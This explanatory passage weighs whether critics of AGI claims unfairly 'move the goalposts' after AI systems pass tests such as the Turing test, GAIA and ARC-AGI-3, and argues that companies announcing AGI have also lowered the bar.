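Defenders of the AGI claims complain that critics demand a new test each time a machine passes the old one. Turing proposed conversation, and when machines managed that, critics asked for common sense, then multi-step errands, then games without instructions. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues argued that, by the standards of 1950, the future Turing imagined is already here. Forrester says that the industry has been extending the definition for years, and that Forrester is keeping to the one it published.

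The charge of moving the goalposts is fair in some cases. Anyone who said that passing the Turing test would prove general intelligence, and then asked for something else when GPT-4.5 passed, should explain why. So should anyone who accepted Mialon and colleagues' claim that a system able to solve GAIA would be a competent general AI, if they now ask for other evidence.

But changing a test can also be a reasonable response to evidence. A doctor who finds that many healthy people test positive for a disease will look for a better test, while the definition of the disease stays the same. Language models showed that fluent conversation is possible without the common sense that accompanies it in people. The new tests measure abilities that people took for granted when they accepted the old one.

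One can tell the two apart by asking whether the critic said beforehand what passing the test would show. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a saturated benchmark would not be proof of AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent. Marcus and Brundage also said beforehand what passing their ten tasks would show.

It also matters whether people could pass the new test. No human could meet a requirement to never make a mistake or to be an expert in every profession. Requiring an AI to give the same answer when a question is reworded would be fairer, if people turn out to do so.

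People who announce AGI have also changed the standard for it, by making it easier to meet. Brockman based his case for the "AGI era" on old mathematics problems and general usefulness, which is much less than OpenAI's charter requires, and Huang once accepted a viral app as enough. Anyone who objects when critics raise the standard after a system meets it should also object when companies lower it beforehand.
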